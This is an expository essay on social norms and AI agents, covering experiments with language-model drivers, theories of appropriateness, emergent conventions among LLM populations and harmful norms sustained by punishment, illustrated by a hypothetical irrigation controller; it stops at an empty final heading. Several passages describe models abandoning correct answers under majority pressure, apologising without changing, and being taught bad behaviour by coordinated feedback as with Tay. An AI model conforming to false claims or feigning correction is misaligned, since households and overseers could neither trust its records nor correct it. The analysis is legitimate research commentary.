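h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

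Entropy is about 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely and about 0.57 when one has a 90% chance. A round lasted about six seconds, so a total of 5.27 averages about 0.85.

Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, describes how much weight people give to another person's gains, as an angle from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. Yang and colleagues calculated it from movement, so a player who drove or walked fast got a low angle and one who held back got a high angle. If one player pushes ahead (20°) and the other gives way (70°), the angles add up to 90°. The sum is lower if both push ahead and higher if both hold back. However, two players who both keep to the average speed get about 45° each, which also adds up to 90°, although neither is giving way. The measure also can't distinguish a considerate driver from one who slows down to look at a phone.

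A player's advantage depended partly on the penalties and partly on whether it started the round closer or faster. Even with an equal start, the vehicle passed first more often.

In the test of the five small language models, a model took over one player at each of 6,924 recorded moments and played for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. When their instructions included the three principles, three models had a lower collision risk than the human players and got through first about as often. A fourth got through first more often without a higher collision risk. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, was still too cautious, though less so than with other instructions. The test was limited because the recorded player could not react to the model.

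For the live trials, Yang and colleagues trained small networks on the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Another 24 people then played 72 rounds each against these networks, believing their opponents were human. The network based on the three principles reached a total score nearly four times that of the network based only on a description of the task. Most of its 43% gain over human pairs went to the people. The network's own score was 24% above the human average, which implies that its partners scored about 62% above that average.

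The gain over other instructions was smaller. A network based on a model that was simply told to fear collisions came within 12% of the best total, so most of the fourfold improvement came from crashing less, which caution alone also achieves. The instructions with the principles also gave the model live readings of entropy and social value orientation that the others lacked, so some of the remaining advantage may come from better information.

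The researchers also trained two programs by reinforcement learning, one on the task's rewards alone and one with extra rewards for following the principles. The estimated risk of collision settled at about 15% for the first and 5% for the second. But the extra rewards included one for raising both players' expected scores, so the second program may have done better partly because its rewards also depended on the other player's expected score.

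Among the programs that only imitated people, one trained on the best human rounds did worse than one trained on all rounds, apparently because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. A controller trained only on data from summers when everyone got along could have the same weakness.

### Norms or good tactics?

Yang and colleagues call the three principles social norms, but this is hard to establish because their method selects whatever raises the score. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan looked for behaviour that self-interest does not explain, but self-interest explains a lot at this crossing. If the other player is certain to go, waiting earns up to 50 points and going means a crash, so a self-interested player would give way even without a norm.

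Predictability may not be a rule that players follow. A round in which both players hesitate is unpredictable, but it is also heavily penalised, since hesitating means changing speed. Low entropy may therefore describe a smooth round rather than cause it. Telling the models to act decisively when a round was deadlocked did help, but that is good advice in many games.

Advantage awareness is the best candidate for a social principle, since a visible difference between the players can settle which of them goes first. When the researchers had copies of the same program play each other, the versions without this principle did worse because identical players had no way to decide which should yield. The principle therefore looks like a convention in Lewis's sense.

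Researchers could test this further by swapping the penalties, so that the vehicle loses 150 points in a crash and the pedestrian loses 100. If players are only being tactical, pedestrians should start going first more often as soon as they understand the new scores. If there is a norm that vehicles go first, players should keep following it for a while and disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Researchers could also use Krupka and Weber's method to measure how appropriate players think each move is.

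The principles, whatever they are, worked with people who had never encountered the program before, and that may be enough for a car at a crossing. The result might change once people know they are dealing with a machine. For example, pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always stops could walk out in front of it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to delivery robots and to AI systems that work alongside people. Some of it would apply to the channel. Households benefit if they can predict early in the week who will get water, and the controller should avoid leaving two families each waiting for the other to start. But a sum of two angles has no obvious equivalent for nine households. And if the controller gave priority to whoever has the advantage, it would favour the family at the head of the channel, which can take water first.

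The bigger obstacle is deciding how to score outcomes. In the crossing game, the researchers defined a good round before they looked for what good rounds had in common, and the players accepted the points as part of the game. To use the same method on the channel, engineers would have to sort past summers into good and bad ones, and people would disagree about how to classify a summer with a record harvest in which two families lost their crops.

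## Norms as learned patterns, without preferences or payoffs

Yang and colleagues could tell good encounters from bad ones because their game awarded points. Game-theoretic models of norms also need numbers, either payoffs or utilities. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain norms without such numbers. They propose that people act roughly as a language model writes, by continuing a pattern based on past experience. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) developed the theory further and used it to challenge rational-choice models, in which people choose whatever brings them the most utility.

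Suppose a farmer lies awake in August. Her field is dry, and it is her neighbour's turn for the water. In a rational-choice model, she compares what she would get by opening her gate with what she would get by leaving it shut. In Leibo and colleagues' model, she answers three questions, which they adapt from James March and Johan Olsen's work on organisations:

1. What sort of situation is this?
2. What sort of person am I?
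3. What does someone like me do in a situation like this?

Her answers might be "a dry night during someone else's turn", "a farmer from a family that keeps to its turn" and "leave the gate shut". The questions describe which information goes into a decision and in what order. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people talk to themselves like this.

Formally, each person has a memory M, which is a collection of past events in words, and a network p, which gives a probability for every way of continuing a text. A decision then takes four steps:

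1. The person observes something, such as a dry field.
2. She retrieves relevant memories from M and adds them to the observation.
3. The network answers the questions one at a time, and each answer becomes part of the text for the next.
4. The network continues the whole text with an action, and the episode goes into M.

In Leibo and colleagues' example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need to remember not to eat it, because the network has already learned that people don't eat plates.

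### Convention, sanction and norm

In this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The formal test is to hypothetically replace a fraction f of someone's memories of one action with memories of another. She is sensitive to convention if she becomes more likely to take the second action as f rises. For example, a farmer who remembered blue flags on her neighbours' gates instead of red ones would fly a blue flag herself.

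A sanction is an action or remark that conveys approval or disapproval. Formally, it is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose the network assigns a 60% chance to the farmer opening the gate and 40% to her leaving it shut. She then hears a neighbour call someone a thief for opening his gate, and the chances change to 30% and 70%. The remark was a sanction that affected her, even though it was about someone else.

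A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. This pattern must hold across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A norm therefore depends on a convention about what to approve of, and the definition includes neither preferences nor payoffs.

This definition classifies some cases differently from Bicchieri's. The nine households know one another, so a rule that exists only on their channel would be a convention of narrow scope, like a family's way of celebrating birthdays. It would be a norm if people throughout the region condemned taking water out of turn. The custom of not irrigating on Sundays is harder to classify. If nobody has ever broken it, there are no precedents for scolding anyone who does, so there may be no convention of sanctioning and therefore no norm. Yet the families keep their gates shut because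 they expect their neighbours to disapprove, so Bicchieri's definition handles this case better.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A new explicit norm is stored in a person's memory and affects her actions only when she recalls it, while implicit norms are stored in the weights of the network and affect her actions without recall. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. When the two conflict, people usually follow the implicit one, much as retraining a language model changes its behaviour more reliably than adding an instruction does.

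This division combines the question of whether people can state a rule with the separate question of whether they have to recall it to follow it. The bylaws may specify exactly when a household must close its gate, but a farmer who has done so for fifty years may do it without thinking.

The theory sets out to explain five facts about norms:

| Fact | On the channel | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Opening a gate out of turn is theft in a drought but helpful in a flood | The situation is part of the text that the network continues |
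| Their content is largely arbitrary | A red flag would work as well as a blue one | People can reproduce any behaviour that has enough precedents |
| People mostly follow them automatically | A farmer closes her gate while chatting to a friend | Practised norms are in the network's weights |
| They can change quickly | Once a few families start sharing by turns, the rest soon follow | Each new precedent makes the next one more likely |
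| Sanctions maintain them | Neighbours gossip about a theft | Sanctions are part of the definition |

The last explanation is true by definition, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. Game theory explains arbitrary norms about as well as their theory does, because a game can have several equilibria. Their theory adds the most in explaining automatic behaviour. A payoff table shows what a farmer would choose after weighing her options, but not why she makes the same choice when she is tired or distracted.

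### The argument against payoffs

Leibo and colleagues' case against rational-choice models has four premises:

1. These models need payoffs or preferences that the modeller supplies from outside.
2. Small changes in these numbers can alter the result, and there is usually little evidence to fix them.
3. A theory without payoffs can explain the same behaviour.
4. It does so with fewer assumptions.

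They conclude that pattern completion is the better theory. They deny that a model needs a separate quantity for people to maximise, not that incentives affect people.

The first premise is largely right. For example, in Bicchieri's utility function, the modeller must specify what the norm requires and how much each person cares about it. But the new theory also relies on outside inputs, because somebody chooses the text that trains the network, writes each person's memories and decides which questions to ask. If engineers simulated the nine households and gave three of them the memory "our family has the oldest claim and is proud of it", they would be supplying a preference for seniority in words instead of numbers.

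The advantage is that preferences can change during the simulation. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who remembers many happy hours listening to Mongolian folk music and concludes that she must be the kind of person who likes it. Similarly, households that have taken turns using water for ten years may come to prefer taking turns because that is how they live. Rational-choice theorists can also model changing tastes, for example with a slow process that shapes the payoffs and a fast one that responds to them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that such additions keep the theory in line with observations the way epicycles did for Ptolemy's astronomy.

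The second premise is also true. In the simplified version of Bicchieri's model, a household with a sensitivity of 0.34 keeps to its turn if it is certain its neighbour will, while one with 0.33 never does. No survey could measure sensitivity that finely. But real groups also have tipping points, so a good model should sometimes react strongly to a small change.

Language models have the same problem. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of identical agents that had to agree on one of two words. Individual agents based on different models had nearly the same initial tendency to choose "her" or "his", but groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". A researcher's choice among these models for the network p could therefore determine the result.

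Leibo and colleagues support the third premise with a general construction. Given a text that states the goal of maximising profit and ends with the question of what to do next, a capable network will continue with the most profitable action. It can therefore imitate any payoff model. A payoff model can also reproduce the network's behaviour, at least for a single situation. If the network gives a 73% chance to leaving the gate shut and 27% to opening it, its behaviour matches that of someone for whom leaving it shut has a utility 1 higher, and who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(utility). In 2024 Leibo and colleagues granted that both approaches are general enough to fit all the facts, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler.

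That is the weakest part of the argument. The prisoner's dilemma needs only four payoffs, while the language models that could serve as p have billions of weights. Leibo and colleagues reply that a reward-based theory also needs such a network to represent common sense, and must then add a reward. This is a fair reply to a rival theory that simulates a whole person, but not to a payoff table, which contains no network.

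The theory also relies on preferences, although the modeller doesn't have to write them down. The 2024 paper assumes that the network makes choices reflecting "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". Rewards are involved too if a researcher uses a chatbot for p, because companies have trained most chatbots on human feedback, often with a reward model.

### Does the theory rule anything out?

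A theory that can imitate every payoff model can fit the data at least as well as they do, but it may rule out very little. It can explain the farmer keeping to her turn as what someone like her does, and her stealing as the result of some other memory coming to mind. The theory makes firm predictions only if researchers fix the network and the memories before they look at the behaviour.

Some of the theory's claims could then be tested. Suppose the households move the daily change of turns from dawn to noon. The theory implies that experienced farmers will sometimes still change turns at dawn when they are distracted, and that practice will correct these lapses better than good arguments for noon. If arguments worked just as well, that would count against the theory. A simple payoff model doesn't predict the lapses, though a model that included habits would.

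Leibo and colleagues also cite a study of bow makers among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. Experts who made effective bows did not know about some of the trade-offs in their designs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This fits pattern completion well, but rational-choice theorists can explain it too, because someone who wants a good bow and can't test every design has reason to copy her elders.

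The theory is therefore more convincing as a way of building simulations than as an argument that payoffs are wrong. It is particularly useful for studying how people's tastes and norms change together, and less useful when a table of four payoffs is enough to answer the question.

### Three tests for any group

If people resemble language models, groups of language models may have norms as well. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn against looking for them by checking whether the models have human abilities, such as understanding what others believe. Machines might sustain norms by other means. Anagnou and Salge therefore adapt a definition from research on animals, which looks only at behaviour, and turn it into three tests:

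1. *Regularity.* Does behaviour become more alike across the group?
2. *Social maintenance.* Do the members' reactions to one another keep the pattern going? Members must be able to affect each other, must act as if something is at stake for them, and must be able to reward or punish each other through it. To find out, remove their means of doing so and see whether the pattern disappears.
3. *Multiple equilibria.* If similar groups start under similar conditions, do they settle on different patterns?

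Suppose all nine households irrigate at night because less water evaporates then. They would continue even if nobody could see or punish anyone else, so this fails the second test. (A pattern that survives still passes if members of the same group enforced it in the past, as with a norm that people have internalised.)

The third test excludes patterns that social pressure forces on every group. Anagnou and Salge's example is high-speed trading, where each firm has to be faster than its rivals. A special cable cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. The firms affect one another's profits, but every such market ends up in the same race. By contrast, the pricing algorithms in an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) settled on prices that varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. The algorithms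 learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

Researchers can compare similar human communities, though they cannot rerun one from the start. A survey of more than 300 Indian villages found that almost everyone within a village split the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but that these terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Engineers could likewise compare channels in neighbouring valleys.

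Oddly, if every community forbids fouling the drinking water and punishes anyone who does it, the rule fails the third test and does not count as a norm, because it has only one equilibrium. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, do count as norms under the tests. The tests are good at separating socially maintained, arbitrary patterns from other regularities, but finding out whether people feel obliged still requires asking about expectations.

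### Copying the majority

Anagnou and Salge's first case study is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. The researchers chose questions that a language model answered correctly on its own. They then put each question at the end of a dialogue in which several other participants had given the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, especially if the majority was large or the model was uncertain.

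This is a regularity, but it fails the second test because the other participants are lines of text and cannot react. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity. People maintain conformity by judging one another. The model has learned the resulting behaviour from their writing, but it does not belong to a group that could judge it.

The model may simply have treated the other answers as evidence. A later experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They used questions without a correct answer and varied the social setting. Five of the six models conformed more when they had a social reason to, such as when the vote was public or would count in a performance review. These models therefore act as if acceptance matters to them, which Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake.

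This could cause a household on the channel to lose its water. Suppose the controller's log correctly shows that it is the ninth household's turn, but the other eight all say it isn't. A person in charge of the gates might give in to stay on good terms with the neighbours. A controller built on a language model might also give in, although it has no such relationships to protect.

### Groups of language models that agree on a name

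The second case study does involve interaction. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested groups of 24 agents, each group made up of copies of a single language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent was told to maximise its points and was shown its last five interactions, but was not told that there was a wider group.

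With three of the four models, the whole group was using one name by about round 15, where a round is 24 interactions. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on one name, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The winning name varied between runs, but some names won much more often than others, even with models whose individual agents showed no significant preference on their first move. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third. One reason was an asymmetry in how agents responded to failure, which testing only their first choices would not have revealed. Agents that had played M and then Q without a match went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M without a match went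 back to Q in only 45%.

The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other name, to groups that had already agreed. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some groups based on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

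Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be reproducing training data about such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it was. Most recognised it as a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the same move as the best choice after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

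Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they questioned answered as if they were facing a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why committed agents can overturn an agreement, or why groups favour particular names. This is a good answer about group behaviour, but the models' familiarity with such games probably did help them coordinate in pairs. The source of that skill hardly matters to engineers, since deployed models will have been trained on the same texts.

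Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared names pass all three tests, although they pass the third only weakly because of the strong bias towards some names. In Lewis's and Bicchieri's terms, the shared names are conventions. Both agents lose points when they don't match, but there is no sign that either expects the other to think it ought to match. The researchers also supplied the points, so the experiment doesn't show what preferences models would have without them.

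The same behaviour can be a norm in a small group and not in a large one. Flint and colleagues found that groups settle on the favoured word more often as they grow, until at some size they always do. That size ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words, and above it the third test fails. In another case, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a developer who had tested only one agent would have predicted the wrong word.

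### Norms that nobody chose

Suppose 24 channels draw on one river and each has its own AI controller. When two channels need water at the same time, their controllers have to agree on which goes first. They could settle on a convention that no engineer wrote and no household voted for, such as letting the upstream channel go first. The letters in the experiment were harmless and interchangeable, but this convention would leave some families short of water every summer. The experiment shows that testing controllers one at a time isn't enough to rule out an unfair convention, though it doesn't show that they would settle on one.

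The households might find such a convention hard to change. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the balance of opinion in a group influences its members, using three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents. Majorities in larger groups had about as much influence as those in smaller groups, or more, while the models' own leanings tended to matter less.

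The share of controllers needed to change a convention could also differ greatly between models. In one group, a single faulty or hacked controller might overturn a good convention, while in another, households might have to replace two-thirds of the controllers to get rid of a bad one.

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues expected that norms would also evolve among machines. Machines copy human norms imperfectly, and some variants spread because they help machines communicate more efficiently. New models then learn from text that older models wrote. Leibo and colleagues warn that such norms could drift away from human values if people have no way to sanction the machines.

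Sanctions work on people because people have something to lose. A household that steals water may get no help clearing silt in spring, but a controller doesn't need that help. It may still react to a sanction as a person would. Anagnou and Salge caution that language models may apologise and promise to improve, then carry on as before. The households should therefore judge the controller by its gate records, and hold the people who run it responsible for what those records show.

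Disapproval can still change a controller if engineers use it as training data. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each community could adapt its own copy of a model and keep correcting it. They propose a delay before a newly learned norm takes effect, so that engineers can test it. They also want the system to check whose feedback it can trust, since a coordinated group could otherwise teach it bad behaviour, as happened with Tay. On the channel, someone would have to decide whether eight families complaining about the ninth are reporting a violation or trying to take its water.

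## Whether a norm that people coordinate on is a moral one

Suppose a tenth household bought land beside the channel last year. It paid a fair price for the land, is willing to help clear silt, and has offered a good price for an hour of water, but the other nine refuse to share or sell any. Without water, its crop will fail. If all ten took equal shares, each of the nine would lose a tenth of what it gets now, and every crop would survive.

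The refusal meets every condition in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. The nine households know the rule and whom it applies to. Each expects the others to refuse and believes the others think it should refuse too. Each would sell if the others did, because the price is good. The nine also disapprove of selling and know that their neighbours disapprove, which satisfies Brennan and colleagues' definition, based on attitudes. The refusal is a norm whether or not the newcomers should count as members of the group, since nine households out of ten are still enough. A controller that learned norms the way Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer did would be especially confident about this one, because self-interest does not explain why people turn down a good price.

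Many people would still call the norm wrong. Their objection leads to a more general argument:

1. Formal models identify norms by what people expect, approve of or punish.
2. Expectations, approval and punishment can uphold almost any rule, including harmful ones.
3. So the fact that a rule is a norm does not make it right to follow.
4. So a machine that aims only to coordinate with people will follow bad norms as readily as good ones.

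The second premise is about how groups work, so evidence can support it. The third step also assumes that a norm can be wrong by some standard other than what people expect and approve of, and some philosophers and economists deny this.

### How punishment can uphold almost anything

Bicchieri's example of honour killing shows that some harmful rules are norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, add that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. This variety does not show how bad a stable norm could be. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) addresses that question by showing that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including harmful ones.

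In Boyd and Richerson's model, members of a group choose whether to follow a rule that lowers their own payoff, and can then give up more of that payoff to punish one another. Strategies that bring higher payoffs become more common. A person using the strategy that Boyd and Richerson call moralistic follows the rule, punishes anyone who breaks it, and punishes anyone who fails to punish. Once this strategy is common, no other strategy can spread if punishment is severe enough.

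On the channel, suppose a household gains 3 by selling water to the newcomers. Each neighbour can punish the seller by refusing to help with the silt, in which case the seller loses 1 and the neighbour loses 0.5. If all eight neighbours do this, the seller ends up 5 worse off. A household that doesn't punish the seller saves 0.5, but the other seven then punish it too, and it loses 7. So nobody sells, and everybody is ready to punish. These numbers don't measure how the rule against selling affects the group or the newcomers. The result would be the same for a rule that helped everyone, as long as a household could gain 3 by breaking it.

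Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, argue that it is unrealistic to explain punishment by an endless chain in which people punish those who fail to punish, and that such a chain looks like a mathematical trick. They rely instead on a slight tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone obeys a rule, there is hardly anyone to punish, so people who never punish gain very little by it, and a weak tendency to copy the majority is enough to keep punishment going. With nine people, one mistake in fifty decisions, and punishment that harms the punisher half as much as the offender, their formula implies that copying the majority needs only about 1% of the weight in how people learn, with the other 99% going to copying whoever does best. Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain cooperation, but the benefit of cooperating cancels out of their condition for the behaviour to continue,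 so the same mechanism would also sustain a rule that benefits nobody.

Competition between groups probably removes some norms that harm the whole group, but it offers little protection to outsiders. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, argue that punishment and reputation can stabilise anything from ruthless spite to cooperation, but that norms which make a group more competitive tend to spread. A group can also gain an advantage by treating outsiders badly, as the nine households get more water by giving the tenth none.

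It is also hard to tell from a norm's immediate effects whether it harms a group. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* suggests that people who exchange holiday gifts, a custom economists consider wasteful, may be investing in relationships that benefit them later. Refusing the newcomers might likewise benefit the nine households by bringing them closer together, but it would harm the tenth family.

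### An experiment with a harmful norm

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would use punishment to uphold harmful behaviour. In the experiment, 232 students in Melbourne played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a common account. In the harmful version, each unit in the account paid 0.2 units to every member of the group. A player who contributed one unit therefore lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2 overall. In a neutral version, each unit paid 0.25 to every member, so contributions did not change the group's total.

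In half of the groups, players could see what the others had contributed and then pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone. The average contributions per round were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful version | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Almost three-quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once. Most punishment came from people who contributed more than the others in their group, and most of it fell on people who contributed less. Revenge was unlikely to be the reason, because players did not learn who had punished them and their identifying labels changed every round.

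To find out whether a norm was involved, Abbink and colleagues showed the rules of the harmful version to another 115 people and, following Krupka and Weber's method, paid them to guess the most common rating of each contribution's appropriateness. Whether or not the rules allowed punishment, more than half rated contributing nothing as inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Some of these people also saw the record of a real game. Among those whose game allowed punishment, people who saw more of it tended to rate contributing nothing as more inappropriate. A controller that learns norms from sanctions could likewise take the harshness of the nine households as a sign that their rule matters.

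The effect was fairly small. Contributions in the harmful version were far below the maximum of 20, and the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 of the 600 units they received over the whole game, not counting the penalties. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the players applied a familiar norm of fairness or generosity in a setting where following it did harm, rather than inventing a cruel rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people enforce norms without checking the consequences, but weaker evidence that a group would enforce a rule against a victim. *Human and nonhuman norms* also reports considerable disagreement about how much people punish outside economic games, and why, so it is unclear how far such results carry over to ordinary life.

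The general argument requires only that some harmful norms meet the same formal conditions as good ones, so its second premise does not need the words "almost" and "any". A modeller should expect such harmful norms because, in the models by Boyd and his co-authors, the conditions for a stable norm do not depend on whom the norm harms.

### Would it still be wrong if the rule changed?

People do seem to distinguish mere customs from something more serious. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have studied this by describing misdeeds to children and asking a few standard questions. Typical answers look like this:

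| | Hitting another child | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be all right in a country with no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| How bad is it? | Very bad | Not very bad |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone | There is a rule against it |

Turiel calls the first kind of misdeed moral and the second kind conventional. Children make this distinction from about age three or four, and researchers have found similar patterns in many countries. Larry Nucci, who worked with Turiel, asked such questions of young people from Amish communities, which forbid work on Sunday. Nearly all said that Sunday work would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but most said that hitting would still be wrong.

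In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this work in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They pointed out that most of the harmful acts in earlier studies were the kind that happen in a playground, and asked adults about other kinds. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. About half of the participants said this was all right if the story was set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, but very few did if it was set in the present. In another story, an instructor physically abuses soldiers in training, and many more people accepted this if the authorities allowed it. Both acts plainly hurt someone, yet many people's judgements of them depended on time or authority, which is supposed to happen only with conventions.

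Paulo Sousa and colleagues replied in *The Morality of Harm* (2009), after repeating part of the study and asking people to explain their answers. They argued that people who accepted the harm often did not see it as unjust, for example because they thought it served a purpose. On this view, the moral pattern appears when people see an act as both harmful and unjust. This revision seems reasonable, but it makes the test less useful for the channel, because the nine households and the newcomers disagree about whether the refusal is unjust.

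The engineers could still use the questions to learn how the nine households regard their rule. If the households said that selling to newcomers would be fine once their council allowed it, they would be treating the rule as a custom, and it might be easy to change. If they said instead that newcomers have no right to water in any valley, whatever any council decides, they would be making a moral judgement by Turiel's test, but it could still be a bad one. The test sorts judgements by how people hold them, so it cannot show which are correct.

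Bicchieri's test for telling social norms from moral ones is whether a person would keep following the norm if she learned that others don't. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of someone who tells the truth almost without thinking. If she would go on doing so after realising that people systematically lie, the norm is a moral one for her. Guilt can't distinguish the two, because people can feel guilty about breaking a social norm too.

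This test identifies the people most likely to change a norm. Abbink and colleagues remark that a moral revolutionary's ideals can conflict with those of the whole community, whereas a social norm cannot conflict with what everyone in the community thinks. Suppose one of the nine households would give the newcomers water whatever the others did, a second would do so once one household had, a third once two had, and so on. The first household could then start a change that ends with all nine sharing. If its preference were also conditional on what the others did, no household would start.

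But people can be just as unconditional about bad rules. One family might refuse water to newcomers even after the other eight had relented. Kelly and Davis stress the wish to follow a norm for its own sake, which can be strong enough to make martyrs. They think any kind of norm can inspire it, even one of etiquette. If they are right, the strength of a family's conviction is poor evidence that its rule is good.

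### If morality is itself a convention

The people who condemn the nine households also learned their moral views somewhere, perhaps in communities that share water in a drought and expect others to do the same. If so, the dispute may be between a local norm and a more widespread one, with no neutral standard to settle it. The economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore and the philosopher Gilbert Harman each developed a view of this kind.

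Sugden argued in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) that rules of property can emerge without anyone designing them. People who compete for a resource can avoid fighting by following a rule about who gives way, such as letting whoever came first keep it. Once the rule is established, people are hurt when others break it and resent them for it. Most of us dislike being resented, so we come to feel that we ought to keep the rule. Sugden thinks this gives conventions moral force whether or not they make society better off. His principle is roughly that if everyone in a community follows a rule, and anyone who follows it is better off when the people they deal with follow it too, then each person has an obligation to follow it.

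The nine households may well have such an obligation to one another, since each household that refuses to sell may lose water if another one sells. But the newcomers always have to give way and never get a turn to take, so they would be better off if the others broke the rule. Taken literally, Sugden's principle does not oblige the newcomers to accept the rule. A household that shared its water would wrong its eight neighbours at first, but the obligation would lapse once enough of them had started sharing. On this view a reformer can be in the wrong until the reform succeeds, which many people will find hard to believe about the first families to shelter escaped slaves, for example.

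In *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore argues that our sense of fairness evolved because it helped people choose among many possible equilibria, probably starting with how to share food. In his view, fairness has no authority from outside human life, and no social arrangement lasts unless it is an equilibrium. A reformer should therefore look for another equilibrium that people would regard as fair and that would leave them better off.

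For example, suppose the channel carries 90 units of water a week, so each of the nine households gets 10. With the newcomers' help, the households could keep the channel cleaner, and it would carry 105 units. Ten equal shares would be 10.5 units each, so everyone would gain. Binmore's approach gives the nine a good reason to change their rule and explains how the new one could last. It gives them much less reason if the newcomers are too old or ill to help, because cooperation would produce no gain to divide. Yet many people would think that an ill family has at least as strong a claim to a share of the water.

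In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman compared moral judgements to calling something large, which makes sense only in comparison with something else. He argued that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we rely on an agreement we share with that person. Such agreements are mostly unspoken and consist of people's intentions to act in certain ways as long as others do. Harman gave the example of a contented professional killer whom criminals raised to have no concern for outsiders. He thought it odd to say that this man ought not to kill, although we can still call him an enemy and try to stop him.

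Harman saw evidence for this in the common belief that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. If morality comes from an agreement between strong and weak people, everyone has reason to accept a ban on harming each other, but the strong gain less from a duty to help. Such an agreement would forbid the nine households from wrecking the newcomers' gate, but might not require them to share water. The newcomers' best hope would be to find something in the existing agreement that supports them. If the nine already accept that nobody should let a neighbour's crop die when there is water to spare, they would have to explain why this family is not a neighbour. Reformers can point out such inconsistencies or propose a new agreement. But on Harman's view, they cannot call the old agreement wrong by a standard that binds everyone, because no such standard exists.

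These views are hard to refute by pointing to norms that seem terrible, because their defenders can attribute that reaction to another convention. A better reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is justified. Counting may have started with traders and herders, but a trader can still get a sum wrong. Defenders can answer that arithmetic has ways to check a sum that do not depend on what traders accept, and that nobody has found an equivalent for morality. The main disagreement is over whether one exists.

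Even so, none of the three views implies that a rule is right simply because people coordinate on it. Sugden's principle depends on who gains when others comply, Binmore's on which other arrangements are possible and would seem fair, and Harman's on what people have agreed to, including commitments they may be ignoring. A model that recorded only the nine households' expectations would lack the information to apply any of these views. So the fourth step of the argument is stronger than the third, because someone who thinks morality is a convention can still worry about a machine that follows whatever norm it finds.

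### What the controller should do about it

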